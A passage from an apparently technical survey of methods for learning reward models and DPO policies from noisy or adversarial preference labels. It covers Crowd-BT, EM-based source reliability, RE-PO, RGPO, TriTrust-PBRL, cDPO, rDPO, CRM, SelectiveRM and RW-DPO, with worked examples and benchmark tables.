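In this flip model, the source forms a preference as Bradley-Terry predicts, then reports it with probability $q$ or its reverse with probability $1-q$. With $q$ at 1, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. With $q$ at 0.5, either item is equally likely to be reported as better, whatever the gap in their scores, so a spammer's labels have no effect on the scores. With $q$ at 0, each label counts as the opposite label from a fully reliable source, so Crowd-BT can use the work of someone who misread the instructions. *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* (2016) notes that even a fully reliable worker can prefer the item with the lower score, because the worker's choices follow the Bradley-Terry probabilities.

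The alternative, the scaled model $\sigma(\alpha m)$, multiplies the margin $m$ by a trust coefficient $\alpha$. Both models remain in use. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) includes Crowd-BT and a version of the scaled model among its baselines.

If $\alpha$ equals $2q-1$, the two models nearly coincide at small margins. At large margins they differ a lot. Here are the probabilities that a source prefers the higher-scoring response, with $q$ at 0.8 and $\alpha$ at 0.6:

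| Margin | Ordinary Bradley-Terry | Flip model | Scaled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 95% | 77% | 86% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 80% | 97% |

The flip model describes someone who misclicks one time in five regardless of difficulty, whereas the scaled model describes someone who gets obvious comparisons right but struggles with close ones.

If a source prefers a response that the reward model scores 6 points lower, the gradient on the margin is about 0.58 under the scaled model and 0.007 under the flip model, which treats the label as an error. The flip model therefore protects well against stray errors, but a source under it can hardly correct the reward model when the reward model is confidently wrong.

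### Expectation-maximization, step by step

Expectation-maximization (EM) fits the flip model by alternating between computing how likely each label is to be correct and updating each source's estimated reliability. Dawid and Skene also used EM, which they called "slow but sure".

The expectation step asks how likely each label is to be correct. If the source has reliability $q$ and the current model gives probability $p$ to the preference that the source reported, Bayes' rule gives

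$$w = \frac{qp}{qp + (1-q)(1-p)}.$$

If a source with reliability 0.7 reports a preference that the model gives probability 0.2, the label is correct with probability 0.14/(0.14 + 0.24), or about 0.37. That probability becomes the label's weight.

The maximization step then makes two updates. It trains the reward model on both directions of the comparison, with weight $w$ on the reported preference and $1-w$ on the reverse:

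$$-\big[w\log\sigma(m) + (1-w)\log\sigma(-m)\big],$$

where $m$ is now the margin in favour of the response that the source chose. It also sets the source's reliability to the average weight of its labels. The procedure repeats both steps until the numbers settle.

Suppose the source has given four other labels, and the model assigns each of them probability 0.9. Each label's weight is then 0.63/0.66, or 0.95. The average weight over all five labels is 0.84, so the source's reliability rises from 0.70 to 0.84. On the next pass, this higher reliability raises the doubtful label's weight from 0.37 to 0.56, even if the model still assigns that label the same probability.

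Each comparison pushes on the margin with strength $w - p$. For the doubtful label this is at first 0.17, about a fifth of the 0.80 in an unweighted fit. Because $w$ exceeds $p$ whenever $q$ exceeds 0.5, a label from a better-than-chance source always pushes the margin in its own direction, however weakly. The model will fit the opposite preference only if other comparisons push harder the other way.

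The likelihood can have several peaks, so the result can depend on where the fit starts. Chen and colleagues, who alternate between fitting the scores and the reliabilities without the intermediate weights, advise setting every annotator's reliability to 1 and fitting the scores first. This amounts to starting from the pooled fit, which makes sense if the average annotator is better than a spammer. If most are worse, they suggest starting each annotator's reliability at the share of expert-labelled comparisons that the annotator gets right. They also add an imaginary item that wins once and loses once against every real item. Without it, a group of items that never lost to the rest would get ever higher scores.

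They also use the estimates to guide label collection. Their procedure spends some of the budget testing annotators on pairs whose order is already fairly certain and the rest on uncertain pairs. It reached 90% of the best accuracy on real data for 3% of the full labelling cost.

### RE-PO and RGPO

Two methods from 2026 conferences bring this approach to language models. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, run EM during DPO training. Recomputing every reliability over the full dataset after each update would be slow, so they use the current batch. With the settings in their main experiments, each source starts at 0.9, and each batch moves its reliability a tenth of the way towards the average weight of its labels in that batch. RE-PO also works with losses other than DPO's. It turns any preference loss into a probability by comparing the loss for the reported preference with the loss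 for its reverse:

$$p = \sigma\big(L(\text{reverse}) - L(\text{reported})\big).$$

For DPO this gives back the Bradley-Terry model. For IPO, which uses a squared error, the resulting objective can differ from the original one.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) instead cleans the labels before training. Its method, RGPO, needs several annotators per comparison and is closer to Dawid and Skene. Each annotator has a 3 × 3 table of the probability of giving each answer (first response, second response or tie) for each possible true answer. The table can represent habits that a single reliability can't, such as calling everything a tie. EM estimates the tables and the true answers together, without a reward model. An annotator's reliability is the average of the three entries for correct answers.

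RGPO then drops comparisons whose most probable true answer is a tie and weights the rest by how much reliable annotators agree. It computes the entropy $H$, in bits, of the reliability-weighted vote and multiplies the DPO loss by $\frac12[\tanh((1-H)/\lambda)+1]$. With $\lambda = 1$ and five equally reliable annotators, a unanimous vote gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 split gets 0.51. The weighting is therefore mild, since a contested comparison never gets a weight below 0.5.

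Both papers test on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares answers with reference answers. The length-controlled win rate corrects for that judge's liking for long answers. These are the results with DPO:

| Method | Preference data | Model | DPO alone | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-PO | UltraFeedback prompts | Mistral-7B | 28.5% | 35.5% |
| RE-PO | UltraFeedback prompts | Llama-3-8B | 40.8% | 44.1% |
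| RE-PO | MultiPref | Mistral-7B | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| RE-PO | MultiPref | Llama-3-8B | 36.7% | 41.1% |
| RGPO | MultiPref | Llama-3-8B | 35.55% | 38.30% |
| RGPO | MultiPref | Qwen2.5-7B | 50.82% | 51.95% |
| RGPO | HelpSteer2 | Llama-3-8B | 28.78% | 31.82% |
| RGPO | HelpSteer2 | Qwen2.5-7B | 44.34% | 46.42% |

The largest gain, 7 points for RE-PO on Mistral, can't come from weighting sources differently, because the UltraFeedback-based data don't name their annotators. Cao and colleagues treated every label as the work of one virtual annotator, so RE-PO had a single shared reliability and could only weight individual labels. The 7 points are also the best result from several settings that they compared on the same benchmark. Starting the reliability at 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55 instead of 0.9 reduced the gain to between 2.4 and 2.9 points, and changing the update speed reduced it to between 1.6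 and 4.9. Simple label smoothing, which trains the model towards a slightly less certain target for every comparison, beat RE-PO in two of the eight combinations of model and loss.

MultiPref identifies which of its 227 annotators gave each label, so it's the fairer test of weighting by source. RE-PO beat plain DPO there by 3.0 and 4.4 points, and by 2.7 and 4.1 with a different AI judge. But this comparison can't separate the benefit of knowing who gave each label from the benefit of discounting odd-looking labels. That would require a run with one reliability estimate shared by all 227 annotators.

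RGPO's gains could similarly come from changing which comparisons enter training. A simple vote labels 12% of MultiPref's comparisons as ties, while RGPO labels 29% as ties and discards them. In HelpSteer2, the share rises from 12% to 32%. To test the effect of filtering, Huang and colleagues dropped the comparisons in which annotators had reported the least confidence. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, this raised Llama's win rate from 43.7% to 45.2%, while RGPO raised it to 46.6%. On AlpacaEval 2, filtering added only about half a point, compared with 2.75 points for RGPO. Reliability estimates therefore seem to help beyond filtering, at least in this one setup.

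When Huang and colleagues kept the consistency weights but replaced the estimated labels with simple votes, Llama's AlpacaEval score fell to 35.77%, almost the level of plain DPO. With the estimated labels but no weights, the score was 37.48%, so most of the gain came from estimating the labels.

The HelpSteer2 results need more caution. That dataset doesn't identify annotators, so RGPO treated each of the six label positions in a record as one annotator, though each position may contain labels from many people. Huang and colleagues found that the six positions had different scoring patterns, which suggests that the order isn't arbitrary. Training on this dataset also hurt performance. Qwen scored 49.12% before any preference training and 46.42% with the weighted version, which recovered less than half of what DPO had lost.

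The two methods give very different pictures of MultiPref's annotators. In RE-PO most of the estimated reliabilities are close to 1, with a tail of lower values, while RGPO's average is 0.646. The definitions probably explain much of this. RE-PO's Bradley-Terry model already expects disagreement on close calls, so it doesn't count it against anyone, whereas RGPO assumes one true answer per comparison and expects annotators to match it, ties included. RE-PO also starts everyone at 0.9. A reliability of 0.65 therefore has no meaning apart from the model that produced it. Huang and colleagues add that most scores below 0.4 belonged to annotators with very few labels, whose estimates were unstable. (Partial pooling, which pulls such estimates towards the average, belongs with the discussion of priors.)

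### TriTrust-PBRL and signed trust

Hosseini and colleagues apply the scaled model to simulated robots in a method called TriTrust-PBRL. A neural network assigns a reward to each step of a trajectory, and the trajectory's score is the sum of these rewards. Each expert $k$ labels a separate set of trajectory pairs and has a trust coefficient $\alpha_k$, which the method learns along with the reward. TriTrust-PBRL builds on PEBBLE, which alternates between training the policy and asking for new comparisons, so an error in the reward also changes which behaviour the experts see next.

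For one comparison with margin $m$ and label $y$ (1 if the expert prefers the first trajectory, 0 otherwise), gradient descent moves the trust coefficient in proportion to

$$\big[y - \sigma(\alpha_k m)\big]\,m.$$

Suppose $m$ is 2 and $\alpha_k$ is 0, so the model predicts an even split. The coefficient rises by 1 unit if the expert chooses the better trajectory and falls by 1 unit if the expert chooses the worse one, so random choices leave it unchanged on average. If a random expert's coefficient has drifted to 0.5, the model predicts a 73% chance of choosing the better trajectory, and the average movement is (0.5 − 0.73) × 2 = −0.46, back towards 0. Reliable experts therefore end up with positive coefficients, random experts with coefficients near zero, and adversarial experts with negative coefficients.

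All of this depends on the margin having the right sign. If the sign is reversed, reliable experts look adversarial and adversarial ones look reliable. The likelihood is the same either way, so it can't be used to detect the mistake. Hosseini and colleagues prove that once the largest coefficient is fixed at magnitude 1, only this sign and a constant added to all rewards remain undetermined. But the proof requires experts to share some comparisons, and the experts in their experiments share none, so only the common reward network links one expert's labels to another's.

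TriTrust-PBRL uses its initialization to determine the sign of the reward. The reward starts at zero for every trajectory and all experts start with equal trust, so the first step is an ordinary fit to the pooled data. If reliable experts outnumber adversarial ones, that step moves the reward in roughly the right direction. The experts' trust coefficients then move apart, which reinforces that direction.

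Three further changes keep training stable:

- A squashing function and division by the largest coefficient keep all trust values between −1 and 1. Otherwise the coefficient of a very consistent expert could grow without limit.
- An extra weight on each expert's loss, proportional to the size of its trust, makes an expert with trust 0.2 push the reward about 1/25 as hard as a fully trusted one, instead of 1/5.
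- The reward update treats trust as fixed, and the trust update treats the reward as fixed, so the extra weight can't feed back into the trust values.

To test the choice of sign, Hosseini and colleagues generated 500 artificial trajectories with a known reward and gave each of four experts 256 pairs to label. They counted a run as correct if the learned reward had a correlation above 0.5 with the true one. These are the shares of correct runs over 200 random seeds:

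| Experts | Reward starts at zero | Large random start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 0% | 62.5% |

When the method starts from zero, its result depends on whether reliable or adversarial experts are more numerous. Across all 66 possible mixtures of ten reliable, adversarial, and random experts, the method was correct in about 99% of runs when reliable experts outnumbered adversarial ones and near chance when the two were equal. Its results were reversed when adversarial experts outnumbered reliable ones. Random experts made little difference except when the other two groups were nearly equal in size.

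Hosseini and colleagues attribute the failures in the right-hand column to a large random reward pointing in an arbitrary direction, which the trust updates then lock in. An arbitrary direction alone would give the right answer about half the time, well above the observed 18%. A likely reason for the gap is that a large random reward makes confident predictions that no expert's labels support. This lowers every expert's coefficient, and since the coefficients start at only 0.01, reliable experts can end up with negative trust. The same mechanism would explain why three adversaries and one reliable expert did better from a bad start. The problem is avoidable in practice, since at least 92% of runs with a reliable majority were correct when the typical starting margin was 0.5 or less, a range that includes the default for an ordinary network.

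Milder adversaries caused no failures when training started from zero. An expert with only a weak preference for worse trajectories got a negative coefficient closer to zero. An expert who switched at random between honest and reversed answers got a coefficient near zero or slightly positive, so those answers had little influence.

The robot experiments used simulated experts too. On three tasks, one expert in four was adversarial. Hosseini and colleagues compared TriTrust-PBRL with plain PEBBLE and with RIME and MCP, two methods that guard against individual bad comparisons without tracking who made them:

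- On Sweep-Into, where a robot arm has to push an object into a hole, TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for a policy trained on the true reward. RIME reached roughly half of TriTrust-PBRL's rate, and PEBBLE and MCP stayed near zero.
- On Door-Open, TriTrust-PBRL kept a high success rate while PEBBLE's dropped sharply.
- On Cheetah-Run, a running task, it scored about 800, and the best alternative, RIME, scored 570.

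When the fourth expert answered at random instead, the gaps were smaller. RIME and MCP weren't designed for a source whose labels are consistently reversed, so the adversarial results show the value of source names more than any weakness in those two methods.

On Walker-Walk, the fourth task, five experts gave between 500 and 5,000 comparisons in total. With two reliable and three random experts, 500 comparisons gave a score of 263. Replacing one random expert with an adversary raised the score to 533, because the method could invert the adversary's labels but could learn nothing from random ones. The same swap helped in three of the four mixtures where it was possible, but the advantage had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons.

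Hosseini and colleagues also ran the flip model on Walker-Walk, with two reliable experts, two random ones and an adversary. The flip model levelled off around 850 and later fell to about 700, while TriTrust-PBRL stayed at roughly 950. Both likelihoods can describe these experts exactly, so the difference must come from training. Without the extra weight on each expert's loss, the scaled model levelled off at 550, well below the flip model, so the result is better evidence for the stabilising changes than for the scaled likelihood.

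### Expertise that varies by topic

A single reliability estimate per source gives the wrong weights when the source's accuracy varies by topic. Suppose an annotator is right 95% of the time about cooking and 55% of the time about code, and labels equal numbers of comparisons on each, so the estimated reliability is 0.75. If the annotator reports a preference to which the model assigns probability 0.2, the label gets weight 0.43 on either topic. The correct weights would be 0.83 for cooking and 0.23 for code.

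The natural fix is to let the trust coefficient depend on the input. Hosseini and colleagues describe two attempts at this. Czempin and colleagues (2025) learn a reward network and each annotator's expertise together from a fixed dataset, with a coefficient that can vary with the situation. They keep the coefficient from going below zero and use a trusted validation set to choose which version of the model to keep. Daniels-Koch and Freedman, in *The Expertise Problem* (2022), study teachers with different specialities in interactive training based on PEBBLE. They specify the expertise functions in advance and leave estimating expertise from the feedback as a separate problem.

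Keeping the coefficients non-negative is sensible. If they could be negative and vary freely by topic, the sign ambiguity would appear separately in each topic, and the method would need a reliable majority in every one. Splitting sources by topic also leaves fewer labels for each estimate. A developer with a few broad categories and large sources probably still has enough labels, but one with hundreds of annotators and a few dozen labels from each probably doesn't.

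### When the majority is wrong

All of these methods measure reliability by agreement with a consensus that the sources themselves produced, so a competent minority will look unreliable. Suppose three crowdworkers and a specialist label the same 100 comparisons. All four agree on the correct answer in 70 of them. In the other 30, the crowdworkers all prefer a confidently worded but false answer, while the specialist prefers the correct one. EM will estimate reliabilities near 1 for the crowdworkers and 0.7 for the specialist, and will assign a probability near 1 to the specialist having been wrong all 30 times. This happens because EM assumes that errors are independent, and under that assumption the true explanation would require three people to make the same 30 mistakes by coincidence. Adding more crowdworkers with the same weakness would push that probability even closer to 1.

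Three AI judges from one model family may all prefer that family's output, and the fit would count them as three independent sources. Entering them as a single source would reduce the effect of their shared bias. Annotators can also get low reliabilities without making mistakes. If most annotators like long answers, this will happen to those who prefer short ones. Huang and colleagues write that their "true preference" is a statistical summary and not an objectively correct answer, but the method still reduces the influence of people who depart from it, whatever their reasons.

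The pooled fit also follows the majority, but weighting can make the result worse when the majority is wrong. In the earlier example of sources A and B, the pooled margin was 0.62 in favour of detailed answers. With signed trust, the fit inverts B, which has a third as many comparisons as A, and raises the margin to 1.39. If B was right, the correct margin was −1.39, and the weighted fit is further from it than the pooled one. As in this example, the majority may be of comparisons rather than of sources. Hosseini and colleagues gave each expert the same number of pairs, but if training samples all comparisons with equal probability, one large dataset with reversed labels could outweigh several small, sound ones.

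Another reply is that bad majorities are uncommon. Chen and colleagues say that spammers and malicious annotators rarely outnumber the rest. This is plausible for carelessness in paid crowds, but much less so for shared biases, such as a preference for longer responses, which can affect nearly everyone.

Cao and colleagues prove that RE-PO recovers each source's true reliability if the model's probabilities match the true preferences, but this assumes the model already has what training is meant to teach it. In their supporting experiment, the estimates closely tracked the true reliabilities. However, the experiment used GPT-4o's labels as the truth and added errors artificially, so it didn't include a bias shared by most sources. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could make RE-PO treat the wrong labels as reliable. Even a good starting model offers limited protection,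 because in DPO the policy normally starts out identical to its reference model. Every margin is then zero, and the first updates follow the majority of the labels, as in TriTrust-PBRL.

Outside evidence is the more convincing answer, and very little of it is enough to resolve the sign ambiguity. If the correct reward agrees with 80% of trusted labels, the reversed reward agrees with 20%, and a majority vote over nine trusted comparisons picks the right one 98% of the time. A shared bias is harder to catch. In the example with the specialist, the fitted model is right on 70 of the 100 comparisons, so it would probably pass the same check. To expose the bias, the trusted comparisons would have to include enough of the confident, false answers and be labelled by someone who can recognise those answers as false. Chen and colleagues suggest that, without experts, a developer could treat a pair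 as trusted if more than ten annotators ranked it and at least 90% of them agreed, but comparisons chosen that way would contain every bias that the annotators share.

A developer can also examine the annotators who get low scores. Asking them some questions more than once helps separate the careless ones from the consistent ones, who may have different tastes or better information. MultiPref's annotators include both domain experts and ordinary annotators, so comparing the two groups' estimated reliabilities would directly test whether these methods give higher scores for expertise or for agreement with other annotators.

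## Correcting single labels when the source is unknown

Many public preference datasets combine older ones, and merging often removes the record of who gave each label. Without that record, a developer can't estimate how reliable each source is, but can instead judge each label by comparing it with the predictions of a model trained on the whole dataset. A label that contradicts the model may be wrong, or it may be an honest minority answer, so every method needs some assumption about how errors arise.

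### One noise rate for every label

The simplest assumption is that every label has the same probability $\varepsilon$ of being reversed. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, is a form of label smoothing. It trains on the reported preference with weight $1-\varepsilon$ and on the opposite preference with weight $\varepsilon$:

$$L_{\text{cDPO}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m),$$

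where $m$ is the margin in favour of the response that the label names. Robust DPO (rDPO), which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan published in 2024, subtracts the second term instead of adding it, then rescales:

$$L_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Averaged over random flips at rate $\varepsilon$, this equals the ordinary DPO loss on correct labels.

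The two corrections move the margin in opposite directions. In the earlier example of random error, 80% of careful people preferred X, but flips cut that share to 68% and the margin from 1.39 to 0.75. With $\varepsilon$ set to the true rate of 0.2, rDPO restores the margin to 1.39, while cDPO shrinks it further, to 0.44. cDPO's smoothing limits overconfidence but doesn't undo the noise. rDPO recovers the right margin only if the developer knows the flip rate; setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.3 here would give a margin of 2.94.

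Neither loss can tell which labels are wrong. *When Human Preferences Flip*, presented at AAAI 2026, compares such losses by their gradients, that is, by how hard each label pulls the margin in its own direction. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, the pulls are:

| Loss | Model gives the label 90% | Model gives it 50% | Model gives it 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| cDPO | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
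| rDPO | 0.43 | 0.83 | 1.23 |
| Flip model | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

cDPO and rDPO shift every pull by the same amount, so the label that the model most disbelieves still pulls hardest. The last row is the flip model from Crowd-BT with a single reliability of 0.8 for the whole dataset, and its pull weakens when the contradiction is strong. The rDPO pull also never reaches zero. With only one label per comparison, a flexible model can keep lowering the rDPO loss by memorising every label with an ever larger margin.

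In practice, rDPO helps somewhat and cDPO often hurts. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) flipped 10%, 20% or 30% of labels at random and gave both methods the true flip rate. The average win rate was 40.7% for plain DPO, 45.3% for rDPO and 36.8% for cDPO. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) found the same order with 20% of labels flipped. On a helpfulness test, DPO scored 77%, rDPO 79% and cDPO 64%.

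### Sparse errors and errors that depend on the item

R3M, a 2024 method by Bukharin and colleagues, assumes that errors are rare. It gives each comparison its own shift $\delta$, which can absorb a label that the reward can't explain, and charges for using it:

$$-\log\sigma(m+\delta) + \tau|\delta|.$$

Minimising over $\delta$ caps each label's pull at $\tau$ and leaves smaller pulls as they are in plain training. With $\tau$ at 0.5, a label to which the model gives 10% probability pulls with strength 0.5 instead of 0.9. This limits the damage from any one bad label, but even the most implausible label keeps pulling at the maximum strength. Luo and colleagues therefore object that this kind of penalty biases the estimates.

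Their other objection is that the theory behind R3M requires the number of reversed labels to grow more slowly than the dataset. If it grew with the square root of the dataset's size, for example, 10,000 comparisons could contain 100 reversed labels and a million only 1,000. Real error rates don't fall like this when a developer buys more data from the same annotators. The method can still help when the conditions of its proof aren't met. In simulations with 10% to 40% of labels flipped at random, Luo and colleagues found that a logistic regression with the same kind of shift had an average relative error of 0.393, compared with 0.632 for plain DPO.

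Two later methods further reduce the influence of implausible labels. Hölder-DPO (Fujisawa and colleagues, 2025) uses a loss under which a label's influence falls back towards zero as the label contradicts the model more strongly. ROPO (Liang and colleagues, 2025) learns a weight for each comparison while keeping the total weight fixed, so it can discard a label but never reverse it.

*When Human Preferences Flip* instead assumes that the chance of an error depends on the item. Its method, FA-DPO, uses the flip model but replaces the shared rate with a logistic regression:

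$$\varepsilon_x = \sigma\big(\langle\omega, h(x)\rangle + \omega_0\big).$$

The regression's features $h(x)$ are the average and absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, their probabilities under the language model, and their rewards. Networks usually learn general patterns before they memorise errors, so training starts with a warm-up that fits the flip probabilities using what the language model has learned early on. Training then alternates between updating the flip probabilities and the language model. A comparison whose flip probability rises above 0.5 pushes the policy in the opposite direction to its label.

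The paper proves that if the flip probabilities are right, FA-DPO recovers the same policy as clean data would. It also proves that the flip probabilities converge if the policy's preferences are right. In practice neither is known at the start, so the proofs don't remove the circularity that also affects estimates of source reliability.

FA-DPO's features use absolute differences between the two responses, so they stay the same when the responses swap places. FA-DPO can therefore learn that errors are common when the responses differ greatly in length, but not that a label is more likely to be wrong when it favors the longer response than when it favors the shorter one. This means the features can't represent a bias toward long answers, which is among the best-documented biases of AI judges.

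### Selecting labels by agreement

Other methods train only on the labels that fit best, without modeling errors. A model that selects its own training data this way tends to keep the labels that confirm its early mistakes. Zhang, Jing and colleagues' Collaborative Reward Modeling (CRM) uses two reward models to reduce this risk. In each batch, each model ranks the comparisons by how strongly it agrees with their labels and passes the top share to the other model, which trains on them. The share is one minus the estimated noise rate. Each model also trains on comparisons from easiest to hardest, starting with the largest margins, which keeps the two models at a similar level.

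The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on three datasets, HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and Skywork-Reward, after flipping 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels at random. They adapted cDPO, rDPO and ROPO to reward models for comparison. These are the average accuracies over five tests, three of which used RewardBench:

| Method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reward model | 72.6% | 67.8% | 62.8% |
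| cDPO | 72.6% | 69.9% | 61.9% |
| rDPO | 74.1% | 70.0% | 62.3% |
| ROPO | 73.2% | 69.7% | 57.7% |
| CRM | 76.9% | 74.2% | 68.2% |

CRM improved on plain training by 4 to 6 points at every noise level. At 40% flips, most of that gain came from RewardBench, where the three models gained between 5.6 and 9.9 points. On held-out data from their own training sets, they gained only 1.1 points for HH-RLHF and 1.5 for UltraFeedback. A language model trained with the CRM reward model on unaltered HH-RLHF data had a win rate against reference answers of 44% on helpfulness and 55% on harmlessness, compared with 32% and 40% for one trained with the plain reward model, with GPT-4 as the judge and ties counted separately.

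SelectiveRM, a method from ICML 2026, looks for agreement among similar texts. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, apply it to single responses with a label of good or bad, so their results carry over to comparisons only indirectly. The method treats training as a matching problem between labels and predictions. Matching label $r_i$ with prediction $\hat r_j$ costs

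$$C_{ij} = \|z_i - z_j\|^2 + \ell(r_i, \hat r_j),$$

where $z_i$ and $z_j$ are fixed numerical representations of the two texts and $\ell$ measures how badly the prediction misses the label. A label is cheap to match if the model makes a compatible prediction for the same text or for one close to it. Ordinary optimal transport has to match everything, including the errors. SelectiveRM matches only a share $\kappa$, set to one minus the estimated noise rate, and leaves out the most expensive labels.

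With 20% of labels flipped, SelectiveRM lowered the mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Most of this improvement came from leaving out labels, since a version that did not use the distance between texts but still matched only a share of the labels reached 0.065, 0.109 and 0.062. Co-Teaching, an older method in which two networks select data for each other, much as in CRM, had an error of 0.080 on HelpSteer in the same paper, barely better than plain training.

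The experiments trained only a small network on representations from an existing reward model, and these representations already contained much information about preferences. The effects on a trained policy were mostly modest. With Qwen2.5-7B, the share of safe responses rose from 72.7% to 74.5% on HarmBench and from 21.7% to 26.8% on a test of toxic requests.

### Reliability-Weighted DPO

CRM and SelectiveRM can only keep or discard a label, and both need an estimate of the noise rate. Reliability-Weighted DPO (RW-DPO), which Luo and colleagues published in October 2026, gives every label its own weight $w$ between 0 and 1. If $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to the reported preference, the likelihood of the label is

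$$wp + (1-w)(1-p) = \tfrac12 + \big(w - \tfrac12\big)s, \qquad s = 2p - 1.$$

This is the flip model again, with one reliability per label. The agreement score $s$ runs from −1, when the model assigns probability 0 to the label being right, to 1, when it assigns probability 1. The likelihood is linear in the weight, which multiplies the agreement score. A weight of 1 means full trust, $\frac12$ means no influence and 0 means reversal, as with a source's reliability in Crowd-BT.

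With a free weight for every label, the model could explain away anything it didn't fit. RW-DPO therefore charges a penalty for moving a weight away from 1. With $u = -\log w$, the penalty is

$$\varrho(u) = \begin{cases}\lambda u - \dfrac{u^2}{2a}, & u \le a\lambda,\\[4pt] \dfrac{a\lambda^2}{2}, & u > a\lambda.\end{cases}$$

The penalty is zero at $w = 1$ and rises steeply from there, so a small contradiction isn't worth paying for and most weights stay at exactly 1. The curve then flattens, which means that reversing a label completely has a finite price. (A penalty that kept rising in proportion to $u$ would make complete reversal infinitely expensive.)

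Training alternates between the weights and the policy:

1. Fit ordinary DPO with every weight at 1.
2. Compute each label's margin and divide it by a robust estimate of the spread of all the margins. This is necessary because margins grow during training, and a fixed threshold would flag more and more labels.
3. Convert each scaled margin to an agreement score $s$. If $s$ is zero or positive, set the weight to 1. Otherwise set it to
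$$w = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{\varpi(1-s)}{2|s|(1+\varpi)}\right\}, \qquad \varpi = \max\Big(0,\ \lambda + \frac{\log w_{\text{old}}}{a}\Big).$$
4. Train the policy with the new weights and return to step 2.

The developer sets a cut $c$, measured in standard deviations of the margin, and the method uses $\lambda = e^c - 1$. With $c = 1$, $\lambda$ is 1.72, and on the first pass every label with an agreement score above −0.46 keeps weight 1. The method therefore reduces a label's weight only if the model gives that label a probability below 27%. A label with a score of −0.8, to which the model gives a probability of 10%, gets weight 0.71. If the scaled and raw margins are equal, the label's pull on the policy falls much more than its weight, from 0.90 to 0.11.

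On later passes, the weight of the label with score −0.8 depends on the penalty for reversing it. Counting the label as its opposite would improve its log-likelihood by 2.20. Luo and colleagues set the penalty for reversal through a second constant, the weight at which the penalty becomes flat. If this constant is 0.3, the penalty for reversal is 1.03, and the label's weight falls to 0 within about a dozen passes if its score doesn't change. If the constant is 0.005, the penalty is 4.55, and the weight settles at 0.69.

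As with per-source trust, there is a mirror-image solution in which the model treats every label as wrong. The penalty raises the loss of that solution if most labels are right, and the initial DPO fit starts training closer to the correct one. The method therefore depends on that initial fit being roughly right.

### What one annotation can reveal

There is a limit to how well any such method can work. Suppose the true margin $d$ is known and one person has labelled the comparison. A correct label names the favoured response with probability $\sigma(|d|)$, and a reversed label names the other one with that same probability. If correct and reversed labels are equally common, the best possible rule is to call the label reversed whenever it contradicts the margin. Luo and colleagues show that this rule is wrong with probability

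$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}.$$

That is 27% at a margin of 1 and 5% at a margin of 3. Real methods will do worse, because they have to estimate the margin from the same noisy labels. Identifying every reversed label in a dataset of $n$ comparisons requires margins of about $\log n$. For 20,000 comparisons the margin is 9.9, which means fewer than one person in 10,000 would dispute the preference.

Reversed labels are usually in the minority, which makes a contradiction weaker evidence of error. Suppose that 10% of labels are reversed and that 80% of people honestly prefer X, a margin of 1.39. Of 100 labels, 26 will favour Y, of which 18 are honest votes for Y and eight are reversed votes for X. At this error rate, a contradicting label is more likely to be reversed than honest only when the margin exceeds 2.20, a 90% majority. Below that margin, a method that reverses dissenting labels will change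 more honest labels than it corrects.

Luo and colleagues also point out that clear comparisons show which qualities people prefer, while close ones show how strong the preference is, because the share of people who dissent varies much only when the comparison is close. Undetectable errors on close comparisons therefore make preferences look weaker than they are, even when the ranking is correct. No weighting scheme can fix this with only one label per comparison, but labels from more people, or repeated labels from the same person, would help.

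Detection works well when errors fall only on clear comparisons. In simulations where the reversed labels all had a true margin of at least 3.5, RW-DPO flagged 95% of them and only 0.8% of the correct labels. When the minimum margin was 1.5, it flagged 70% of the reversed labels. A much simpler method, which drops a fixed share of the worst-fitting labels, found 94% and 73% in the same two tests, so RW-DPO's elaborate penalty made little difference to detection. Detection was also easier for every method than it would usually be in practice, because Luo and colleagues tuned the settings on a fifth of the data with the correct labels restored. A developer with a merged dataset usually has no such labels.

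### Results with a language model

Luo and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback. They measured win rates against DPO trained on the unflipped labels, using a Skywork reward model as the judge. They also tested PLC-DPO, another method from 2026, which estimates from each margin whether a label is correct, reversed or a tie and mixes the corresponding losses. These are the results after two passes through the data, averaged over three runs:

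| Method | No added flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | not tested | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | not tested | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

With 30% of the labels flipped, RW-DPO beat plain DPO by more than 20 points, and its win rate didn't fall as the noise increased. Other results from the same experiment make it doubtful that RW-DPO did this by correcting wrong labels.

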